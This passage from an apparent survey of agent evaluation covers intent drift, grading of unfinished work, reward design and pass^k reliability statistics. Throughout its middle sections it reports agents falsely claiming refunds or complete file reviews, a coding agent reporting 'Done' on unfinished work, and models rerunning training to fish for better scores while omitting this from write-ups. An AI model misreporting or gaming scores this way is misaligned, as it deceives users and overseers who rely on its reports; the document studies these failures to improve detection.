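*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test in which users replace details and withdraw requirements. A withdrawn requirement stays in the test only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, for the same reason that a pair of databases has to separate two readings. The paper compares eight models on 125 tasks. In the hardest version, the share of tasks they solved completely was 34 to 45 percentage points lower than when they got the final request directly. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.2 to 18.4 per cent.

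In the inspected failures, agents had often dropped the withdrawn requirement correctly. A common error in tool calls was to put a revised value in the wrong place. For example, the hotel guest might move her arrival to the 12th, and the agent might change her departure instead. An agent can therefore notice that the user has changed her mind and still misread what she changed.

A simulated user can spoil this kind of test by restating the full request at the end. In a further experiment with an agent that used tools, the partial-credit score was .103 lower when the user had revised the request along the way. The difference disappeared when the closing messages restated the final request in full. Real customers sometimes sum up what they want, so a restatement can be realistic, but a tester who wants to find misreadings has to leave it out.

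In Zhang, Chao and colleagues' test, the user's wishes can change without her saying so, sometimes because the agent's question has made her reconsider, and she has limited patience for further questions. On the shop tasks adapted from τ²-bench, an agent that never asked questions completed 49.9 per cent, and one that did completed 67.6 per cent. On the shopping site, roughly 45 per cent of tasks failed, but failures that matched a wish the user had given up were fairly rare, at between 4 and 10 per cent depending on the agent. Most failures there must have had some cause other than the agent following the old request.

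The same researchers examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7 per cent had some mismatch between what the user requested and what they intended. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent's reading changed after a user had clearly said what they meant.

### When the user's request stays the same

Measuring interpretive drift in the strict sense requires a user whose wishes don't change, and fewer studies do this. In one condition, IntentFlux has the user give the whole request in the first message and then only confirm, turn after turn, that nothing has changed. The average score was .734, compared with .778 for a single message and .469 for conversations of the same length with revisions. Length alone therefore lowered the score only slightly. But the confirmations were bland, and they probably also reminded the model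 that the original request still stood. Ten turns about unrelated matters such as parking and breakfast would be a harder test.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put agents under more pressure. An agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders push it towards companies with low emissions. After each step, the researchers calculate

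drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit stocks − money in emissions stocks) ÷ total budget

The result is 0 if the agent allocates all the money as instructed and 1 if it allocates all of it the other way. Measuring this at every step shows when the agent starts to depart from its goal and whether it recovers.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, while the newer models barely did. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the experiments. Some models named the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong shares, which is another reason not to rely on what an agent says it is doing. The goal came from a system prompt, so the result may not apply to a customer's request. If it does, a company that starts a conversation with a cheap model and finishes it with a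 better one could find the better model repeating the cheap one's misreading.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) measured how often drift occurred at different points in a conversation, using 449 sessions with assistants designed for older people's care. The researchers labelled 455 of 4,338 assistant turns as some kind of drift. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of turns with drift rose from 3 per cent in the first tenth of the session to 38 per cent between 60 and 70 per cent of the way through. In five of the six session types, drift was most common in the later middle of the session, not at the end. The analysis was exploratory, and its categories are much broader than misread requests, so its figures can't be used as a rate for the hotel agent.

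Other statements about drift are conjecture. Cuadron and colleagues write that errors become more frequent as the context grows and agents act on outdated constraints. They cite earlier work for this, including Laban's, but report no error rates by context length and don't include context length in their regression on write actions. Reminding Qwen3-Thinking of the rules before each write action did raise its success on corrected airline tasks from 58 to 68 per cent. But a reminder could help just as much in a short conversation, and this one concerned the rules and tools rather than the customer's wishes. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) justifies building a supervisor by stating that drift "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", but doesn't measure it. The hotel example fits that description, but it is made up, and none of these studies counts how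 often a customer-service agent loses part of a request that the customer made clearly and never changed.

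## Detecting work that looks finished but is not

An agent can fully understand a request, leave it unfinished and report that it is done. Whether the grader notices depends on what the grader checks. A grader who reads only the closing message can't tell whether the agent issued a refund or only said it did. A rubric based on outward signs, such as passing tests, can leave out what the user wanted. Some results are so hard to check that the user has to rely on the agent's report.

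### A refund that exists only in the message

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686. The database had no record of this, so τ²-bench counts such a run as a failure. But a real customer might not find out until the card statement arrived.

Advani calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task it failed, and looked for cases in 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by models from eight families. In the 1,730 failed runs, a program searched the agent's last message for phrases that indicate success, such as "successfully", or failure, such as "unable". It labelled 616 of the failures (36 per cent) as false successes. Human labels matched the program's in 91.5 per cent of the 200 failures checked. The program doesn't compare the message with the tool calls, so it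 could also count an agent that refunded the wrong card and truthfully said a refund had gone through.

We can use the counts to estimate what would happen if a grader believed the closing message. For the last column, we assume that every agent that passed also claimed success, and that the grader would fail any agent whose message was unclear.

| Domain | Runs | Passed on final state | Would pass on closing message |
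|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 78% | 88% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 78% | 88% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 89% | 89% |

A grader that counted false successes as completed tasks would almost eliminate the 11-point gap between the telephone tasks and the others. It would also favour agents that overstate their work. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If two agents with those rates each completed 80 per cent of their tasks, the grader would score the first at 83 per cent and the second at 96 per cent.

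At the telephone company, only 3 per cent of failures were false successes. Advani suggests that agents make fewer false claims when the user can check the phone, but offers this only as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 cases in a single dual-control domain. Another possible explanation is that agents that get stuck there hand the customer to a colleague more often, which the program counts as an honest failure.

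Advani's experiments also indicate that a language-model judge's verdict can shift with the agent's own account of its work.

### Passing tests and an unfinished job

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's separate copy that the pull request was linked to, so the pull request still had its conflicts. The agent would have received full marks on a rubric that covered only whether the tests passed and whether it had uploaded its work.

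METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared automatic tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

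The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is stronger evidence because the reviewers were people who maintain the projects. Four of them reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68 per cent of those. METR therefore adjusts the models' results:

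adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge ÷ .68

After adjusting for maintainers' strictness, a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted gets a rate of 50 per cent. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the rates from automatic tests. METR concludes that, even with this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

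Not all of those patches are unfinished in the way the refund was. Maintainers rejected some because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem, but rejected others because of style or project standards. Style and standards may not matter to a user who needs a script to work once, but they matter to people who have to maintain the code for years. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments.

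The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recent models still fall short of human standards on other kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Research that costs thousands of dollars to check

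Epoch AI also gave two models a research project whose final report would have been very hard for a reader to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

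Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, once the evaluators had allowed for its slower training and left out improvements that came only from repeating runs. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models reported inflated results because they had repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and used the better scores. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

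According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The write-ups also described the methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the models were cheating or confused. They point out that nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence could still have been misled.

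Experts can sometimes recognise weak research without repeating it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. Those authors had worked on the same questions, though, and few people who delegate research to an agent will know the answer so well.

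### How often agents overstate their work

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher labelled every claim by comparing it with the agent's records, and another checked the labels. In 162 reports (37 per cent), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true by luck. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the error, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

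Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and required the agents to report how much they had reviewed. All the files fitted into each model's context. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent's tools returned even one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't cover every file. In 622 of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its report or didn't mention the gap.

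An agent can have good reasons to skip a file, but the user needs to know that it did. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. The two groups were different runs, some by weaker models, so the skipped files may not explain the whole difference.

Two tests in other fields found the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gives agents long cases to handle on behalf of patients, and *CodeActionBench* (2026) has them write code to control a robot. The results can't be ranked because each study uses a different denominator.

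| Source | Out of | Share with an overstated report |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports on coding work | 37% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | 80% |
| *BABA-Bench* | 717 summaries that clearly claim completion | 32% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Failed attempts, in three set-ups | 15 to 34% |
| Advani | 1,730 failed customer-service runs | 36% |

The robot figures might be higher if every agent had given a verdict, since many attempts ended at a budget limit before the agent could report anything.

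None of these percentages measures intent. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which scores the state of a simulated world separately from the agent's report, found false reports from agents that had made no progress. The agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and the data fit both explanations.

### When the score becomes a training signal

A grader that overlooks unfinished work gives a wrong score. If developers train the agent on that score, they may teach it to leave work unfinished.

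Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used the original τ-bench for training. They first showed Qwen3 models about 2,000 example conversations, then had them practise on the 165 shop and airline tasks with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The agent attempts each task eight times and gets a reward r of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

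advantage = (r − mean of the eight rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The reward depends only on the outcome, so a false pass gets the same advantage as a real success. If two agents returned Mei Davis's bottle but only one asked her first, training would reinforce both attempts equally.

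Zhao and colleagues also removed τ-bench's check that the agent tells the user the required facts, because they found it interfered with learning the right tool calls. So in training, an agent could return the bottle, never mention that the exchange would save 41.64, and still get the full reward.

The largest model's scores rose from 50 to 67 per cent on τ²-bench's shop tasks, from 24 to 45 on its airline tasks and from 25 to 28 on its telephone tasks. The model had trained in an earlier version of the shop and airline, so the small gain on the telephone tasks is the better test of whether its skills carry over. As training went on, the agents also made fewer calls to the calculator, to a thinking tool and to the tool that transfers a user to a human.

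Zhao and colleagues infer that the agents had learned to do without tools that contributed little, which is plausible for the calculator. But a transfer earns nothing in a task that the agent was supposed to complete, so the agents may instead have learned to carry on when they should have asked for help. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the agents' statements to users became more or less accurate.

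#### Rewarding a satisfied user

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, take the reward from the simulated user instead. At the end of a conversation about a food delivery, the model playing the customer rates its own satisfaction. The training signal for each turn is, before normalisation:

satisfaction + quality of the turn − λ × costly action

A second language model scores the quality of the agent's turn, including its logic, empathy and compliance with business rules. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for costly actions, such as offering compensation, because an agent can easily satisfy a customer by giving away too much money. The cost term is 1 if the agent takes such an action and 0 otherwise, and its weight λ increases while average costs are over budget.

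The penalty protects the company but not the customer. If an agent falsely says a refund is on its way, the customer may be satisfied and the company has spent nothing. Only the score for the turn could then count against the agent, and only if the model that assigns the score notices the false claim. This follows from the formula, but Gao and colleagues don't report seeing it.

In two projects, researchers saw training for approval produce the appearance of quality. Yang and colleagues recount that in SALMON, an earlier project, an assistant in training began to add notes calling its own answers helpful or perfect, and its developers had to introduce a principle against judging its own performance. More recently, in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to simulate the results of tool calls got higher scores from a judge without becoming more accurate. It is reasonable to infer that customer-service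 agents would learn the same thing from satisfaction scores, but these two cases don't show it directly.

### Checking the work before reading the report

The most direct remedy is to grade the final state before reading the agent's report. This would catch the missing refund, but the grader has to check the right state. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version, so a grader would also have needed to check the version number. For research like Fable's, checking the state means repeating the experiments, which may take as much work as the original research.

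Comparing each claim with the tool records takes fewer resources. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and looks for evidence of each. They tested it on 2,356 claims they had labelled themselves. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. Given only a short request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. Only the detector flagged one agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll", when the list had a "Load more" button.

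The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it can be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there, although that installation normally creates it. The method also needs complete records, including those of any other agents that did part of the work. It can check only the claims in the report, so finding important omissions, such as Sol's repeated training runs, also requires searching the records for what the report left out.

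Automated checkers of finished papers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on a set of policy research papers with one error each. The share of errors found by the best checker rose from about 30 per cent to 99 per cent in the eighteen months to July 2026. But a paper may not contain evidence of what went wrong. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports a study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and presents this as a sign of how little a check of the final manuscript can establish.

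Hiding the agent's narration from a judge helps only a little. Advani measured how well judges separate false successes from real ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from .58 to .64, the best result of any judge, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. These judges are now old, and somebody should repeat the experiment with current ones. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on newer models and found that 78 per cent had weakened or disappeared.

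A simple program trained on labelled conversations did better than the judges at choosing which ones people should review. When it flagged 10 per cent of runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs were fine. The program also did much worse when Advani moved it between the airline and the shop, so each company would need labels from its own conversations.

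People should also check a random sample of the passes for false ones. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If 5 per cent of passes are false and the reviewer recognises every one, reading 20 passes gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and reading 59 gives a 95 per cent chance. But reviewers make mistakes. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted, so the sample should include some unlabelled human work to show how strict the reviewers are.

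## Repeating trials and measuring reliability

A genuine pass shows that an agent did a job correctly once. If Mei Davis made the same request again, the conversation might go differently and the agent might not return the bottle, so testers run each task several times. How they should summarise the results depends on what the agent is for.

### Every time, or at least once

A programmer who has an agent write ten versions of a function can test them all and keep one that works. The relevant figure is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Customer service is different, because a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong flight. For this kind of work, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If a task succeeds with probability p in each run:

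pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers average both pass^k and pass@k over all tasks. The two are equal when there is only one run. With more runs, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. For example, an agent with a 75 per cent chance of success on each run has a pass^4 of .32 and a pass@4 of .996.

Most customers bring a request only once, so pass^1 estimates the share who get good service better than pass^k does at higher k. Pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get it solved, which matters to a company that has to promise its customers a result.

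### Estimating the chance from a few runs

Nobody knows p exactly. If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, there are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the runs, and C(c,k) of those picks contain only successes. This gives the estimates that Yao and colleagues use:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Any k runs picked without looking at the results are independent, so the chance that they all succeed is p^k. Averaging over every possible pick keeps the expected value at p^k.

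Estimating p as c/n and raising it to the power k gives a result that is too high on average. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing and the tester runs the task twice. The true pass^2 is .25. The tester sees two successes a quarter of the time and one success half the time, so this estimate averages .25 × 1 + .50 × .25 = .375. The unbiased formula counts only the cases with two successes, so it averages .25.

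The next table applies the formulas to a task with six successes in eight runs.

| k | pass^k, unbiased | (6/8)^k | pass@k, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .75 | .75 | .75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = .54 | .56 | .96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = .21 | .32 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | .10 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the drawback of the unbiased formula, which gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which ran the 507 Thinkingbox tasks 20 times each, uses the shortcut because the unbiased formula hardly separates agents on difficult tasks. But with 20 runs and k = 20, the shortcut counts a task the agent failed once as 0.36 of a success. This raises Kimi-K3's pass^20 from 13.4 to 17.6 per cent. The reported figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53 per cent, equals the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula. The number of tasks passed in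 every run is therefore a safer basis for comparing the models.

### How success is spread over tasks

Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k.

| Success rate on each task | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | .60 | .02 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 20% on the other half | .60 | .50 |
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | .60 | .60 |

In general, pass^k lies between two limits:

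(pass^1)^k ≤ pass^k ≤ pass^1

It reaches the lower limit if every task has the same chance of success, and the upper limit if each task either always succeeds or always fails.

In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61.2 per cent on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25 per cent. The drop shows that the agent was erratic on some tasks, but it must have handled others almost perfectly. If it had been equally erratic on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent. If it always passed a quarter of the tasks, for example, it would have averaged about 48 per cent on the rest.

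The Thinkingbox results show the same effect in current models.

| Model | pass^1 | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed | Tasks in between | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra passed every trial on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice for someone who could make 20 attempts and recognise a good one. Astra is the safer choice for a hotel or an insurer on the tasks it can do.

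Astra's failures are consistent too. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed. Retrying wouldn't help Astra's customers with those. A company could send such requests to human staff if it can recognise them in advance. Kimi-K3's failures are harder to plan for because they are spread over most of the test.

### What spoiled runs do to pass^k

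The simulated user takes part in every run, so its mistakes also lower pass^k. Suppose it spoils a share q of the runs, making success impossible, and each run of every task has the same independent chance of being spoiled. If the agent succeeds with probability p in the other runs, then:

pass^k = ((1 − q) × p)^k

A perfect agent has p = 1, so no agent can score above (1 − q)^k.

| Runs spoiled | Highest possible pass^4 | Highest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^20 |
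|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | .92 | .85 | .67 |
| 6% | .78 | .61 | .29 |
| 13% | .57 | .33 | .06 |

Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand and found that the simulated user made critical errors in 6 per cent of telephone conversations and 13 per cent of airline ones. At the higher rate, an agent that made no mistakes could still have a pass^8 of .33, and a developer could conclude that it was unreliable and waste time trying to fix it.

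The limit is less severe if the errors cluster in particular tasks. If the same 13 per cent of tasks failed in every run and the others never did, a perfect agent would score .87 at any k. An unclear private instruction could make a task fail every time. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs in the shop and traced four to a typo or ambiguity in the instruction. Such faults lower pass^1 and pass^8 by similar amounts, while random lapses by the simulated user lower pass^8 far more than pass^1.

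Technical faults have the same effect as random lapses. Thinkingbox counts a run as failed if the connection to the model breaks down or the test software crashes. If that happened in only 1 per cent of runs, the highest possible pass^20 would be .82.

The limit may also differ between agents that face the same simulated user. In an audit of Thinkingbox conversations, two language-model judges checked the simulated user's replies for unsupported or contradictory claims. They flagged 0.4 per cent of its replies to Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9 per cent of its replies to GPT-5.2. These rates can't be used directly in the formula, because human reviewers who checked a sample of the flagged replies confirmed only about half, and not every such reply prevents success. But the gap is large enough that testers should measure spoiled runs separately for each agent.

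### How many runs, and how many tasks

The choice of k greatly affects how reliable an agent looks. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task has a pass^3 of .73, a pass^4 of .66, a pass^8 of .43 and a pass^20 of .12. A pass^3 from one test therefore can't be compared with a pass^8 from another. The number of runs, n, must be at least k, and a larger n gives a steadier estimate because it provides more sets of k runs to average over.

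Repetition was already affordable in 2024. Yao and colleagues report costs per shop task of $0.38 for GPT-4o as the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user. One run of all 115 tasks would then cost about $70, and eight runs about $560. (The paper gives about $200 for one run of each task, which would fit three runs better.)

For pass^1, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs. Twenty runs of one baggage request show precisely how the agent handles that request, but they say little about refunds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* expresses this by splitting the variance of the average success rate into two parts:

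variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ n) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose an agent always passes half of 100 tasks and has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of the others. With one run per task, the standard error of its average pass rate is 4.9 percentage points. Running every task 20 times reduces it only to 4.0 points, because the differences between tasks remain. Running 200 tasks once each reduces it to 3.5 points with a tenth as many runs.

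A confidence interval should therefore treat the task as the unit. The Thinkingbox researchers draw 507 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all 20 results for each task together, and recalculate the average. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. For Claude Opus 5, the range is 62.8 to 70.2 per cent. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have given an interval of only about 0.9 points either side of 66.5, a quarter of the proper width. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 61.9 per cent, would then have been well below that for Opus 5, although the proper intervals overlap.

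#### What changes from run to run

Pass^k also depends on how much the runs differ. In τ-bench, the differences come from the two language models, one acting as the agent and the other as the user. In the original experiments, the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user, so most of the variation began with the simulated user's wording.

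Thinkingbox does nearly the opposite of τ-bench. The opening message is identical in all 20 runs, the simulated user has a temperature of 0.3, and most of the agents have a temperature of 1. An agent could score worse in Thinkingbox because of its own randomness, and worse in τ-bench because it handles rewording badly. Real customers sometimes misremember a booking number and sometimes get it right, but neither test varies the simulated customer in this way between runs.

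### Reliability beyond repeated success

Pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how consistently it does so. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose 12 measures in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how a system fails.

| Group | What the researchers measure |
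|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and how large its errors are overall |
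| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately, because a rare but catastrophic error would barely change an average.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

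A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. An agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent on every task would score .04. One with a rate of 100 per cent on half the tasks and 20 per cent on the others would score .68.

With few runs, this measure makes agents look more consistent than they are, for the same reason as the pass^k shortcut. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. An agent that passes at random half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more uneven, so it would score .20 on average. The preprint's figures need extra caution because readers found a mistake in its calculation of outcome consistency.

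#### Small gains over two years

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

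The detailed results are more useful than the overall score. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Most coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. The wording changes in every run of a test with a simulated user, so this weakness would also lower pass^k.

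Newer models had also become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always at recognising their own failures. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and passes 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but a company can't use its confidence to decide which cases a person should check. Models had generally improved at telling successes from failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

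The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Another possible explanation is that weak models fail repeatedly, which the formula counts as consistency. When an agent's success rate on a task rises from 20 to 60 per cent, its outcome consistency falls from .36 to .04. Slow progress in consistency therefore isn't necessarily bad news, and the measure should be reported with the success rate.

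The airline results come from only 26 tasks, so each task makes up almost 4 per cent of the sample. The researchers tested one agent design for each benchmark and used a language model to judge safety. They set the temperature to zero where the model supported it. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability if developers need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably can still be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but it may be unacceptable for issuing refunds that nobody checks.

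### The bank with 698 documents

The banking tasks in τ³-bench are the clearest case of both pass^1 and pass^k staying low. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the bank and its 698 documents. An agent starts with 14 tools and has to find the names of another 51 in the documents before it can use them. The 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest needs 33 calls.

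GPT-5.2 with low reasoning plays the customer, following a script that includes rules for specific situations. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer may mention that they just found one in a jacket pocket.

The researchers ran each task four times and compared several ways of searching the documents.

| Agent and access to documents | pass^1 | pass^4 |
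|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning, search by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning, given the documents it needs | 39.7% | 26.8% |

The best pass^1 with search was slightly higher, at 25.5 per cent, for GPT-5.2 using ordinary file commands. The best pass^4 with search was the 13.4 per cent in the table, meaning that the agent passed 13 of the 97 tasks in all four runs. Those 13 tasks account for 52 of its 96 successful runs. On the other 84 tasks, it passed 44 runs, or about one in eight.

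Even with the right documents from the start, GPT-5.2 passed only 32.7 per cent of runs. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute first, but many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked. In another task, the customer says that the bank has approved all the disputes, and agents paid out without checking, although the bank's system had just shown that one dispute was still under review.

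Errors by the simulated user can't explain the low scores. Two annotators with customer-service expertise found critical ones in four of 194 conversations, or about 2 per cent. If that share of runs were spoiled at random, a perfect agent could still reach a pass^4 of .92.

Shi and colleagues found that file commands beat the other search methods by about two points, averaged over models. On 97 tasks, a gap that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. It was statistically significant because they compared the same model on the same task under each method, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. Anyone comparing two agents on the same test can also pair their results by task.

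### Scores in late 2026

Banking scores have since doubled. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. The three scores differ by less than one task in 97, so their order means little.

The ranking gives one score per model and omits both pass^k and the name of the model that plays the customer. With a pass^1 of 51.3 per cent, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7 to 51 per cent, so the agent could be dependable for almost no requests or for half of them. Leaving out pass^4 matters much less for the telephone tasks, where a pass^1 of 99.1 per cent implies a pass^4 of at least 96 per cent.

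CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, reports both the average success rate and pass^3 for the baselines in its 2026 competition. GPT-5.2 has the higher average success rate, at 68 per cent to Claude Opus 4.6's 67, but Opus 4.6 leads on pass^3 by 58 per cent to 53. Opus 4.6's pass^3 is 80 per cent on the basic tasks but only 46 per cent on tasks where the agent has to resolve an ambiguity.

Thinkingbox has the most thorough recent figures, from 20 runs per task with GPT-5.4 mini as the simulated user. Even the top-ranked agent, Claude Opus 5, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all 20 runs. Results also vary by type of business. Opus 5 had a pass^1 of 80.7 per cent on shop tasks but only 50.0 per cent on hotel bookings, where GPT-5.4 reached 68.1 per cent, so a hotel that chose its agent by the overall ranking would have picked the weaker one for bookings.

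Princeton's older *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which uses the original airline tasks, is less helpful because its updates are paused. Sierra's *τ-Bench leaderboard* gives more detail about how each score was produced, with links to the prompts, settings and code. Sierra marks an entry as verified if it includes the complete trajectories and the result has passed independent validation. Readers can use those trajectories to count the successes on each task, calculate pass^k, and check whether the agent or the simulated user caused each failure.

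## Auditing the test before trusting its scores

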